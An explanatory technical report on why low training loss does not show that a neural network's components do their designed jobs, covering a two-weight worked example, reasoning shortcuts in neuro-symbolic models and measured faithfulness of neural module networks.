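# Can gradient descent verify that a neural network's structure works as designed?

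## What successful training does and does not show

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its designers choose the general form of the function, called the architecture, and an automatic procedure called training sets the weights. Designers often also intend the parts to do particular jobs. For example, one module should find the objects in a picture and another should count them. A low error on the final answer shows that the network as a whole computes roughly the right thing on the data at hand, but it does not show whether each part does its intended job. Gradient descent, the standard training method, can still help to check a design, because researchers can also use it to search inside a trained network. The result of such a search means little without a control, which is the same search run where it should fail, for example on a network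 with random weights.

Training needs examples with known right answers. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers, and the gradient lists how fast the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts from each weight a small multiple of its entry in the gradient. *An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026), a set of Stanford course slides, shows how a computer calculates the gradient by working backwards from the loss, one operation at a time. At a multiplication, the gradient for each factor is the incoming gradient times the other factor.

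Here, a component is any part of a network that its designers can point to, such as a layer, a module or a named unit, and its intended function is the input-output job they meant it to do. End-to-end training adjusts all components together using only the end-task loss, which depends only on the final output. The intended functions appear nowhere in this procedure. Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, pointed out that designers never formally assign the roles they have in mind, that "nothing enforces" them, and that even checking them afterwards is hard. Some designers now acknowledge this in their own papers. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) divides a layer into blocks of neurons and notes that this division determines where the modules are but gives them no semantic role.

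### An example with two weights

A simple example is a network with one input, x, and two components. The first component multiplies x by a weight w, and the second multiplies the result by a weight v, so the output is v·w·x. The correct output is 6x, and the designer intends w to be 2 and v to be 3.

With x = 1, the loss is (vw − 6)². The intended pair, w = 2 and v = 3, brings it to zero, but so does any other pair with vw = 6, such as w = 1 and v = 6, w = 60 and v = 0.1, or w = −2 and v = −3. The gradient is 2v(vw − 6) for w and 2w(vw − 6) for v. Both are zero whenever vw = 6, so gradient descent stops at whichever of these pairs it reaches first. More data would not single out the intended pair, because for any other nonzero x the loss is x²(vw − 6)², which has the same minima.

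If training starts instead at w = 1 and v = 1, the initial loss is 25 and both gradient entries are −10. With a step size of 0.01, both weights rise to 1.1, then to about 1.205. They stay equal and settle near 2.45, the square root of 6. The trained network multiplies by six perfectly, but neither component does what the designer meant. Anyone who read the first component's output as "twice x" would be wrong, because it is about 22 per cent larger than that.

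The starting point decides where training ends, as a few more starts show (for very small steps):

| Start (w, v) | w² − v² | End (w, v) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | (2.45, 2.45) |
| (1, 2) | −3 | (2.16, 2.77) |
| (2, 1) | 3 | (2.77, 2.16) |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | (−2.45, −2.45) |
| (1, 2.45) | −5 | (2, 3) |

The middle column explains the last. In the limit of infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, w changes at the rate −2v(vw − 6) and v at the rate −2w(vw − 6). Both w² and v² therefore change at the rate −4vw(vw − 6), so w² − v² stays constant. The intended solution has w² − v² = 4 − 9 = −5, so training reaches it only from a start where the difference is already −5. Someone who did not know the solution would pick such a start only by chance.

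Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed this system with a general target s in place of 6. They traced the conserved quantity to a symmetry in which multiplying one weight by any factor and dividing the other by the same factor leaves the error unchanged. *Position* (2025), a paper on layerwise linear models, gives a closed formula for the weights at every moment, which implies that weights that start equal stay equal.

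Much larger networks have the same symmetry. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves a version of the conservation law for deep networks, including convolutional ones, whose units are linear or apply the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. For every hidden neuron in a fully connected network of this kind, gradient flow preserves the difference between the sum of the squares of its incoming weights and that of its outgoing weights. Real training takes finite steps, so the law holds only approximately. In the two-weight example, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − 4η²(vw − 6)², where η is the step size. At η = 0.01, the first step from (1, 2) shrinks the difference by 0.64 per cent.

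L2 regularisation, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, pulls the network further from its design. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves, for a generalised form of the conservation law, that this penalty drives the imbalance to zero exponentially fast. If the designer sets w = 2 and v = 3 by hand and then trains with a small penalty, training moves the weights off those values. Their squares sum to 13, while the squares at the balanced solution, w = v = √6, sum to 12.

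None of this is a software bug. Programmers test for bugs in gradients with a method called gradient checking, a name that could be confused with the subject of this report. The PyTorch software library's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026) describes the method. It computes the derivatives by backpropagation, estimates them again by moving each input slightly up and down and measuring the change in the output, and compares the two sets entry by entry. At w = v = 1, moving v to 1.001 and 0.999 gives losses of 24.990001 and 25.010001, so the estimated slope is −10, which matches the formula. The code passes at both (2, 3) and (2.45, 2.45). Gradient checking tests whether the program differentiates the function correctly, not which component does what.

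### Beyond rescaling

In the example, both weights do multiply, and the designer was wrong only about the scale. The discrepancy is no worse than that in some larger networks, but it can be. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports a test with four inputs, four nonlinear functions to learn and four separate modules, followed by three fully connected layers that mix the modules' outputs. When the modules were five layers deep, each came to compute one of the functions, up to a linear scaling, but when they were shallow, the mixing layers did some of the nonlinear computation. The final outputs matched the targets, so checking only those would not have revealed that later layers were doing part of what the modules were meant to do. In principle, the modules could have passed their inputs on unchanged and left nearly all the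 computation to the later layers.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of how much two networks with the same behaviour can differ inside. The study used small networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, so that each network draws one picture. These networks are easy to inspect because the picture shows the output for every possible input, and each hidden neuron's response makes a picture too. An open-ended evolutionary search called Picbreeder had produced a network that draws a skull, and Kumar and colleagues trained a second network by gradient descent to draw the same skull. Although the outputs matched, the evolved network came close to having a single piece of machinery for each regularity in the image, whereas the trained one had split the same regularities into redundant fragments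 that interfered with one another. Varying single weights also isolated individual underlying features of the image far better in the evolved networks than in the trained ones.

These are toy networks, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that gradient descent must always produce such disorder. The finding that it can is enough for the present question, because even a complete test of input-output behaviour, which nobody can run on a large model, would not have distinguished the two networks. Networks built from explicit modules can also reach correct answers through wrong intermediate steps, which can be detected only by inspecting those steps.

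Failed training is also inconclusive, because a high loss may mean only that gradient descent did not find a solution that the structure allows. Glasmachers stacked copies of a small module that had to pass on one of ten symbols through a narrow layer of four units. A single copy learns this easily, and a chain of copies that each do it solves the whole task, so the structure allows a solution. Yet the training effort grew roughly tenfold with each added module. With five modules, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations.

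### An old complaint

Designers noticed the problem early. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the LSTM, a network with memory cells meant to hold information over long stretches of a sequence. The paper also describes what it calls the abuse problem. Early in training, the network can often reduce its error without storing anything over time, and it "will thus tend to abuse memory cells", for instance as bias cells, whose constant activity other units use as an adjustable threshold. Two cells may also end up storing the same information. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber worried mainly about speed, since it can take a long time to free a misused cell for its proper work. They suggested either adding a memory cell only once the error has stopped falling, or giving the cells' output gates negative starting values of different sizes, so that the cells contribute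 almost nothing at first and come into use one after another.

One of their experiments used the first remedy. The network had to predict the last symbol of a sequence from the first, 100 steps earlier, and the architecture offered hardly anywhere to store that first symbol except a single memory cell. The LSTM succeeded in every trial. Although low error alone would not be good evidence that the cell stored the symbol, the result is good evidence here because the network had so few alternatives.

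The LessWrong post *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* turns the complaint into a general argument. The goal is a model of the world in which a person could point to the part that stands for a diamond. Suppose programmers write a fixed simulator of quantum chemistry and let a search choose only the initial state of the simulated world and a set of rules for reading predictions off it. The simulator's known meaning is supposed to make the state readable too. But a chemistry simulator is rich enough to contain a working computer, so the search could arrange the simulated atoms into one that runs a quite different and more efficient model of the world, and use the reading rules to pick up its results. The predictions would be excellent, but the programmers would not find a diamond where they expected one in the simulated world.

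This is a thought experiment about an idealised search with unlimited computing power. It does not show that gradient descent, which moves in small steps from one starting point, would ever build a computer out of atoms. The counting argument still applies, however. Above some level of expressive power, the settings that use a structure as intended seem to be far fewer than those that predict just as well in some other way, and the loss does not favour the intended ones. The post's author thinks that learning structures with a fixed meaning is possible, but that it takes much more than defining and naming the parts. A commenter replied that, besides limiting what a model can express, one could look for information that many different successful models share.

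### Where the architecture gives a guarantee

The post names one case in which designers get the behavior they intended, the convolutional network common in image recognition. A convolution layer slides one small filter along its input and applies the same weights at every position. For example, a filter with weights a and b might output, at each position, a times the value there plus b times the value just before it. The input 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 then gives 0, 0, 5a, 5b, 0, 0. Shifting the input one place to the right shifts the output one place too, giving 0, 0, 0, 5a, 5b, 0. This holds for any a and b, so training cannot change it.

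A convolution layer is translation equivariant, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output. The post calls this property translation invariance, but strictly, an invariant output would not change when the input shifts. Weiler explains in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance* that the network needs a further operation for invariance, such as taking the maximum over all positions. Weiler also proves that any linear layer with this equivariance must be a convolution.

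The guarantee covers only how responses move, not what the filter detects, and real networks weaken it. Many networks move the filter several pixels at a time to save computation, and *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) shows that equivariance then holds only for shifts by multiples of that stride. Equivariance can also fail at the edges of the image. If the 5 in the example above is in the last position, the output is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5a, because the 5b falls off the end. With a = 0 and b = 1, the maximum over all positions is 0 for an object at the edge and 5 for an object anywhere else, so the maximum depends on where the object is.

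Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, found that trained networks exploit image boundaries to detect absolute position. A one-layer convolutional network with a final maximum learned to classify, without error, whether an image patch lay at the top left or the bottom right. A truly invariant network would do no better than chance on this task. ResNet-18, a standard image network, could still do it with a 128-pixel border around the scene. The theorem applies to an ideal layer, so anyone relying on it has to check that the network in use meets its conditions.

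### Gradient descent as a search tool

Outside such special cases, someone has to examine the trained network, and gradient descent can help with this too. It first builds the network by adjusting the weights to lower the end-task loss. The researcher then holds those weights fixed, or frozen, and uses gradient descent to train something else, such as a small model that takes the network's internal values as input or a pattern that selects some of its weights. The new loss can express a claim about a particular component, which the end-task loss did not.

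The two-weight network shows how this can mislead. With the weights frozen at w = v = 2.45, we can test whether the first component "contains" the intended doubling by training one extra number, c, to bring c·w·x as close as possible to 2x. Gradient descent finds c ≈ 0.82 and the error drops to zero, so one might report that the component contains the doubling, up to a change of scale. But the same test on a control, an untrained network with w = 1, also reaches zero error, with c = 2. Any nonzero w passes, so the first result shows only that w is not zero.

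A search over richer transformations can find structure that examining single neurons misses, but it raises the same doubt. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) studies recurrent networks that receive noisy evidence about motion and colour at once and must report whichever one a context signal selects. The researchers looked for two separable parts of the networks' internal activity, where removing one would damage only the motion task and removing the other would damage only the colour task. Across ten training runs, they found almost no such separation among individual units or after any rotation of the activity. They found clear separations once they allowed general linear transformations, which can stretch and skew as well as rotate. These may well be real structure that the narrower searches could not reach, but a freer search can also fit more by chance.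 Running the same search on networks that should have no such parts would help distinguish the two explanations.

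## Stating the design as a testable claim, and asking whether the data could enforce it

A search inside a trained network needs a target, and "this module finds dogs" is too vague to be one. A testable version states which inputs it covers, what output to expect, how much error to allow and what result would refute it. For example, the inputs might be daylight photographs from one model of camera, with up to five dogs, each at least 40 pixels tall. The module should draw one box per dog, and a box is correct if its overlap with a hand-drawn box is at least half the area that the two cover together. The module is allowed to miss up to 5 per cent of the dogs. In a fresh sample of 1,000 dogs, a module exactly at that limit would miss about 50, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 70 misses would refute the claim and 52 would not. The claim also needs a limit on boxes drawn where there is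 no dog.

The designer should also decide in advance whether a wolf or a toy counts, and which differences are harmless. In the two-weight network, training ended at w = 2.45, so the claim "the first component doubles its input" is false, but "it multiplies by some positive constant" is true. If the designer chooses between these wordings after looking at the weights, the test cannot fail.

Designers usually believe more about a network than that its output is right. Suppose a second module counts the boxes, and the network's answer is the number of dogs. The design then involves five claims, each of which can be false while others are true.

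| Claim | A way it could fail | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The module's output is right | It boxes foxes too | Compare the output with the right answer |
| The output carries nothing extra | The exact edges of the boxes encode the breed (leakage) | Try to recover the forbidden information from the output |
| Later components use it | The counter relies on cues that reach it by another route | Change the boxes by hand and watch the count, or train a map between the network and the intended algorithm |
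| The network does worse without the structure | A network with no separate dog finder counts just as well | Remove or replace the module |
| All this holds on new kinds of input | The boxes go wrong in snow | Repeat the other tests on the new inputs |

Sometimes designers want several modules to divide the work but don't specify which module should do what. No single module then has a right answer to be checked against, so the test has to measure how the modules divide the work. Training a mask that keeps some weights and deletes the rest addresses the related question of whether the weights that do a job are in the module where the designer expects them.

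### Counting the solutions that fit

Before training, one can check on paper whether the data could force the module's output to be right. In the two-weight network, the data could not, because infinitely many solutions fit every example. When a module outputs symbols from a fixed list, one can count the solutions that fit.

The theory comes from neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network reads symbols from an input, such as the digits in two images, and fixed rules combine them into an answer, such as their sum. The training data usually contain only the answers, because labelling the symbols is expensive. In DeepProbLog, a well-studied example, the network gives a probability to every combination of symbols, and training raises the total probability of the combinations that lead to the right answer. For two digits with the sum 1, this total is P(0,1) + P(1,0), so the loss is equally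 low whether the network reads the digits as 0 and 1 or as 1 and 0.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of reading symbols that makes the training answers as likely as possible but does not match the true symbols. It also shows how to count shortcuts. Let g be the true symbols in an input, α(g) the symbols the network reads, and β the rules. The reading α fits the data perfectly if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training. One such α is the intended reading, which leaves g unchanged, and all the others are shortcuts.

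The count assumes that each input determines its true symbols, which excludes a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7. It also assumes that the rules give exactly one answer for each combination of symbols, that the data is unlimited, that the list of symbols is correct, and that the network is flexible enough to learn any of the readings counted. It covers only readings that always treat the same symbols in the same way, but a network can also split its probability between two readings. For DeepProbLog and similar methods this does not matter, because under the same assumptions every such split that fits perfectly is a mixture of consistent readings that fit perfectly. A survey by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, gives the general theorem. If there are no consistent shortcuts, and a mixture of readings with different answers can never be as confident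 as the readings themselves, then any model that reaches the maximum likelihood has the right symbols.

The simplest case with a shortcut is XOR, which outputs 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. If one reader handles both bits, it can read each bit correctly, flip each bit, read every bit as 0, or read every bit as 1. The last two options give the answer 0 instead of 1 for the input (0,1). Flipping gives the right answer on all four possible inputs, because two bits differ exactly when their opposites differ, so more data cannot rule out flipping.

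A network that reads the two bits jointly has far more freedom, because it can map each of the four inputs to any of the four pairs, giving 256 possible maps. Of these, 16 fit the data, because (0,0) and (1,1) share an answer, so each can be read as either one, and the same is true of (0,1) and (1,0). In general, an answer shared by M combinations multiplies the count by M to the power M. Marconato and colleagues point out in their survey that a more informative answer can remove the problem. If the network has to output 2a + b for bits a and b, only the intended reading fits, because each pair has its own answer.

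With digits, the choice of training examples matters as well. Suppose one shared reader sees images of the digits 0 to 3, may output only the values 0 to 3, and trains on the sums of the pairs (0,1) and (2,3). The values for 0 and 1 must add up to 1, and those for 2 and 3 must add up to 5, so four maps fit:

| Reads 0 as | Reads 1 as | Reads 2 as | Reads 3 as | Sum it gives for the pair (0,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
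| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Adding the pair (0,2), whose sum is 2, leaves only the intended map.

This result depends on the list of permitted values. If the reader may output any integer from 0 to 9, the original two pairs allow 12 maps. Adding (0,2) leaves two, the correct map and one that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. The pair (0,0) would rule out the wrong map, because only the value 0 doubles to 0.

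It is also easy to assume too much about the network that reads the digits. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) mostly count one-to-one maps, in which no two digits get the same value. In one of their examples, with the digits 0 to 4 and the pairs (0,0), (0,1), (2,3) and (2,4), the intended map is the only one-to-one map that gives the right sums. But reading 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3 also gives the right sums, and so does reading them as 4, 1 and 2. The usual loss doesn't keep a neural network one-to-one, so it is safer to count maps without that restriction. Their software can count with or without it.

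The software uses a logic solver to search for any map, other than the intended one, that fits the rules. If the solver finds one, the designer adds a label that rules it out and runs the check again. In another of their examples, eight one-to-one maps for four digits fit the sums. Labelling one digit leaves two maps, and labelling a second leaves one. Checking only whether pairs of symbols can be swapped would miss some alternative maps. For example, if each of three symbols must be one more than the last, with 0 following 2, swapping any two breaks the rule but shifting all three by one does not. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

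For larger tasks, *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a program that counts shortcuts exactly or approximately before any training. When the data include every combination of three bits, the program finds 6 solutions for AND and 24 for XOR. The 6 solutions are the ways to assign the three true bits to the network's three outputs. XOR has four times as many because it also allows flipping any two bits or none. With a single training example, the count for XOR rises to 192.

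Some shortcuts do not exchange symbols. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) notes that if the answer is only whether a sum is odd or even, a network can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a cruder shortcut, in which a network can satisfy the rule "if P then Q" by always reporting that P is false, and never learn to recognise Q.

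### High accuracy with the wrong symbols

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested whether trained networks take shortcuts, which a count above one does not show. They used DeepProbLog and two systems that instead penalise outputs that break the rules, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. The training data included every combination of symbols, and for each system they kept 30 trained models with near-perfect likelihood. On three-bit XOR, every model had taken a shortcut, even though the network received the true bits as input, so no perception was needed. On sums of two handwritten digits, 97 per cent of the DeepProbLog models took a shortcut, as did 83 per cent of the Semantic Loss models and 100 per cent of the Logic Tensor Networks models.

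When the researchers made each system read the symbols separately, the share fell to zero on both tasks. This is consistent with the arithmetic for a single shared reader. Flipping all three bits reverses the XOR answer, so the shortcut that works with two bits fails with three. With sums, pairs of equal digits determine each digit's value.

In another experiment, reading the digits separately was not enough when some combinations were missing from training. The training data covered only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. The table gives F1 scores, which balance false alarms against misses and run from 0 to 100.

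| System | Sums | Digits | Digits, with some digit labels and an entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 88.0 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 41.5 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | 98.6 |

Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10, so the scores near zero mean the readers were consistently wrong. The entropy penalty encourages a network to use all the symbols. No single remedy repaired all three systems, and even the best combination raised Semantic Loss only to 61.5. Marconato and colleagues suggest that its score stayed low because it predicts the sum with an extra neural layer, which gives it more freedom than the other systems have. Its answer therefore need not follow from the digits it reports.

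A second task with the same symbols can also help. On a small data set of three digit pairs, all three systems scored about zero on the digits when they trained on sums alone. With products alone, they scored between 38 and 78, and one digit was never identified correctly. Training on both gave at least 98. The choice of pairs still matters, because a sum and a product together determine two numbers but not their order. The survey by Marconato and colleagues mistakenly gives the pairs (4,5) and (3,2) as an example in which adding the product task leaves only the intended map. A system that swaps 4 and 5 gets the same sum, 9, and the same product, 20. Adding an overlapping pair such as (4,3) would rule out such swaps.

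The evidence from real images is less clear. On dashcam pictures with 21 yes-or-no symbols, such as "red light" and "pedestrian", DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the permitted driving actions and 39.4 on the symbols. Confusing pedestrians with red lights doesn't lower the action score, because the rules require stopping for both. Training with symbol labels raised the symbol score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. But a network trained only on the symbol labels reached 60.3, so much of the shortfall from 100 probably comes from hard images and poor labels. Shortcuts more plausibly explain the 21 points between 39.4 and 60.3.

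Confused symbols do the most harm when the rules change. Bortolotti and colleagues built a synthetic version of the driving task and tested the trained models under rules for an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency. DeepProbLog's action score fell from 80 to 62, and Logic Tensor Networks' score fell from 82 to 72. An ordinary neural network's score fell further, from 93 to 47, but the network has no explicit rules to replace, so its drop is weaker evidence about its symbols.

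Choosing a different neuro-symbolic system is unlikely to solve the problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argued that shortcuts can affect any system whose loss does not depend on the quality of the symbols. Labelling the symbols is the most direct remedy, but a flexible enough network can fit the labelled combinations and still misread the rest, so in the worst case every combination needs labels. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes reducing the labelling by having the network compare each input with prototypes built from a few labelled examples. According to the survey, if the symbols form well-separated clusters in the network's internal space, one labelled example per symbol removes as many shortcuts as full labelling. The prototype method worked on arithmetic and logic benchmarks but not on the dashcam task.

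Without labels, one can train several networks and compare the symbols they produce. If all of them fit the data perfectly but disagree about the symbols, the task has shortcuts. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has none, since the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

### When training data determine the modules

Some results guarantee recovery without labels for the symbols. The survey reports a theorem by Wang and colleagues for a single reader applied separately to k items. The theorem requires that k copies of one symbol never give the same answer as k copies of another. Sums meet this condition, since 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 all differ, but two-bit XOR does not, because (0,0) and (1,1) both give 0.

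Under this condition, a low enough error on the answers forces a low error on the symbols, but the bound is loose. The symbol error is at most a constant times the k-th root of the answer error. For pairs, ignoring the constant, the bound allows 10 per cent of symbols to be wrong when 1 per cent of answers are wrong. The root appears because the condition guarantees a wrong answer only when the reader makes the same mistake on two copies of a symbol at once. If it makes that mistake a tenth of the time, it gets both copies wrong about a hundredth of the time. The number of training examples the theorem requires also grows steeply as the permitted symbol error shrinks, roughly as one over that error to the power k.

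When modules output continuous numbers, the possible maps can't be listed and counted, but the structure of the task can still determine what each module computes, up to a simple change. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* trained a network on functions of the form χ(ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)), with a separate module for each input. For a bell-shaped target such as exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)), the modules should compute the squares. They did, up to an added constant and a scale factor, and the network gave good answers far outside its training range.

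If the later stage receives only the sum of the two outputs, algebra shows why so little freedom remained for this target. Suppose the squares are a and b, and the modules compute p(a) and q(b). The answer is different for every value of a + b, so p(a) + q(b) must determine a + b. If p and q are continuous, they must then be straight lines with the same slope. The data can therefore enforce the claim that each module computes the square, up to a shift and a common scale. If the later stage received p(a) and q(b) separately, it could undo many other distortions, and the data would enforce less.

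A more general theorem concerns hypernetworks, which generate the weights of another network. In *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) built a teacher network from known modules and trained a student on the teacher's behaviour. They prove that, with unlimited data, the student can recover the modules up to a linear transformation without seeing every combination of them. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of modules.

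The phrase "up to a linear transformation" allows a system's modules to differ from the expected ones. If one system adds modules A and B in varying proportions, another with modules A + B and A − B can produce all the same mixtures, since 3A + B, for example, equals 2(A + B) + (A − B). Someone who expected to find A in the first slot would find A + B there. The theorem supports the claim that the right modules can be recovered by combining the system's modules, but not that each has its own slot.

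In experiments with finite data, Schug and colleagues found that modular networks learned solutions that worked on new combinations, while networks without modules did not. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* reports that standard networks can also handle new combinations if they are large enough and have enough training data that covers the space of tasks well. When they did, a linear formula could recover the parts of the task from the networks' internal activity. Success on new combinations is therefore poor evidence that a network depends on its designed modules, because a large enough network may succeed without them.

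### Why gradient descent may miss the only solution

These theorems describe the networks that fit perfectly, but training may not reach one. *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks* (2020) acknowledges this limitation of its theory, although its experiments suggested that training does tend to find modular solutions. Glasmachers's chains of modules had a perfect solution, but training usually missed it. Training can also miss a division of labour that the architecture allows.

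The XOR example shows how this can happen even with a single number to learn. Suppose one shared reader reads each bit correctly with probability q, whether the bit is 0 or 1, and training raises the probability of the right answer over all possible inputs. With two bits, the answer is right if the reader gets both right or both wrong, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². The slope is 2(2q − 1), so training increases q if it starts above 0.5 and decreases it if it starts below.

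With three bits, the answer is right if the reader makes no mistakes or exactly two, which has probability q³ + 3q(1 − q)². The slope is now 3(2q − 1)², which is positive everywhere except at q = 0.5, where it is zero. Training therefore pushes q up from 0.4, but q rises more slowly as it approaches 0.5 and stalls there.

| Starting q | Result with two bits | Result with three bits |
|---|---|---|
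| 0.6 | q = 1, every bit right | q = 1, every bit right |
| 0.4 | q = 0, every bit flipped, perfect answers | q = 0.5, answers no better than guessing |

This holds for small steps without noise. Random variation between training batches could move the reader past 0.5, and it would then continue to the right solution.

The three-bit task has only one perfect solution, but the reader that starts at 0.4 still does not find it. The failure is at least visible, because the loss stays at the level of guessing. With two bits, the network that starts badly ends with zero loss even though it gets every symbol wrong. Choosing data that leave only one solution is therefore worthwhile even when it does not make training easier, because the designer can see from a poor loss that something went wrong.

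## Comparing a component's output with the right answer

The most direct way to test a component is to write down what it should output for a sample of inputs and compare that with its actual output. This measures the component's faithfulness, or how closely its output matches its intended function. Neural module networks suit this test because they turn each sentence into a small program and run every step with a separate module. For "All the dogs are black", the program is `equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`. The find module should pick out every dog in the picture, and the filter module should keep only the black ones. If the two counts match, the sentence is true.

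An object detector first proposes boxes that may contain objects. The find module gives each box a probability, and the filter module multiplies that probability by a score of its own. Suppose a picture shows two black dogs and a white one, and the program is `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`. The modules can reach the right count without doing their jobs:

| | Black dog | Black dog | White dog |
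|---|---|---|---|
| Find, as intended | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter's score, as intended | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Product | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Find, doing filter's work | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Filter's score, doing nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As in the two-weight network, the answer depends only on the product. The longer program for "All the dogs are black" exposes some errors in the find module, because it also counts that module's output alone. If the module returned only black dogs, the two counts would always agree and the network would answer "true" for every such sentence. Smaller errors still go unnoticed. With one black dog and two white ones, a find module that misses a white dog makes the counts 2 and 1 instead of 3 and 1, and the answer is still "false".

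### The 2020 experiment

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) measured how far the outputs of trained modules differ from the intended ones. Earlier studies had mostly inspected a few examples by eye. The researchers used NLVR2, a data set in which each example is a pair of photographs and a sentence that is true or false of them. They gave the network the right program for each sentence, so a wrong module output could not be the result of a bad program. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should select.

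A module selects a box by giving it a probability above 0.5. A selected box matches a drawn one if their overlap is more than half the area they cover together. Precision is the share of selected boxes that match a drawn box, and recall is the share of drawn boxes that match a selected one. The F1 score, given here on a scale from 0 to 1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

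With the most flexible counting module, the network answered 71.2 per cent of examples correctly, compared with 71.7 per cent for LXMERT, a model without modules. The network's faithfulness score was 0.11. Even perfect modules could have reached only 0.89, because the detector did not always propose a suitable box. The most faithful variant scored 0.47 for faithfulness and answered 68.7 per cent of examples correctly.

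The flexible network's average precision and recall were both 0.39, far above its F1 score, because Subramanian and colleagues computed F1 for each example before averaging. Suppose a module selects only one of 20 dogs in one example. In the next, there is one dog and only one box matches it, but the module selects all 36 proposed boxes. Average precision and recall are then both above 0.5, but average F1 is 0.07.

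The researchers also tried other scoring rules. Pooling the boxes from all examples gave 0.11 for the flexible network and 0.38 for the best variant, with a ceiling of 0.77. Averaging over every use of a module gave 0.39 and 0.55, with a ceiling of 0.92. The best variant scored higher each time, but 0.39 is a bad score under the second rule and would be a fairly good one under the first. The tables don't include an untrained network, which would show how much a module can score by chance.

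### Three remedies

The flexible counting module multiplies each box's visual features by the box's probability, adds up the results and passes the total through neural layers. Because it receives the visual features, it can learn to recognise and count the objects itself. Training then does little to make the find and filter modules perform their intended functions.

One remedy is a counting module with less capacity. The simplest version adds up the probabilities and has no weights, so training can correct a wrong count only by changing what the earlier modules output. But it counts badly, because two overlapping boxes on one dog count as two dogs, and 20 boxes with a probability of 5 per cent each add up to one object. A slightly larger version, with fewer than 300 parameters, learns to discount overlapping and improbable boxes but still receives no visual features. Both versions raised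 faithfulness to 0.28, and the larger one lost less accuracy. A correct total does not prove that the modules chose the right boxes, since two wrong boxes also add up to two. This may be why the score stayed so far below the ceiling.

Supervising the modules' intermediate outputs can make them more faithful. Subramanian and colleagues first trained the find and filter modules on questions such as "Are there any red cars?" from GQA, another data set, which already had labelled boxes. An extra loss rewarded high probabilities for boxes that closely matched a labelled object and low probabilities for boxes that hardly overlapped one. They then trained the network on NLVR2 without any box labels. Faithfulness rose from 0.28 to 0.36 with no loss of accuracy, so the labels don't have to come from the target task.

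The last remedy is to limit which words affect each module's input. In `filter[red](find[car])`, the find module should receive only the word "car". But modern language models represent each word by a list of numbers that also depends on its neighbours, so the numbers for "car" in "red car" can carry the information that the car is red. The find module can then look for red cars, which leaves the filter module with nothing to do. Subramanian and colleagues prevented this by computing each module's input from only the words meant for that module. In one example, the find module found the llamas in an image when its input excluded the rest of the sentence. With the full context it had selected none, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and none of the llamas was eating.

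| Counting module and other changes | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Sum of probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Under 300 parameters | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Same, words without context | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| Same, box supervision | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Same, both | 68.7 | 0.47 |

Together, the last two remedies add 0.19 to the score, more than the 0.13 total of their separate gains. But not every module improved. Between the first and last rows, the find module's score rose from 0.12 to 0.52, while the relocate module's score fell from 0.27 to 0.21. The relocate module moves from an object to a related one, such as from a dog to its tongue.

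Each remedy has a drawback. Simpler modules can learn less, and supervised ones need more labels, as Berlot-Attwell (2021) points out in the review *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner goes further, with most of its operations fixed by hand. Those operations are faithful by construction, but the system cannot learn new ones.

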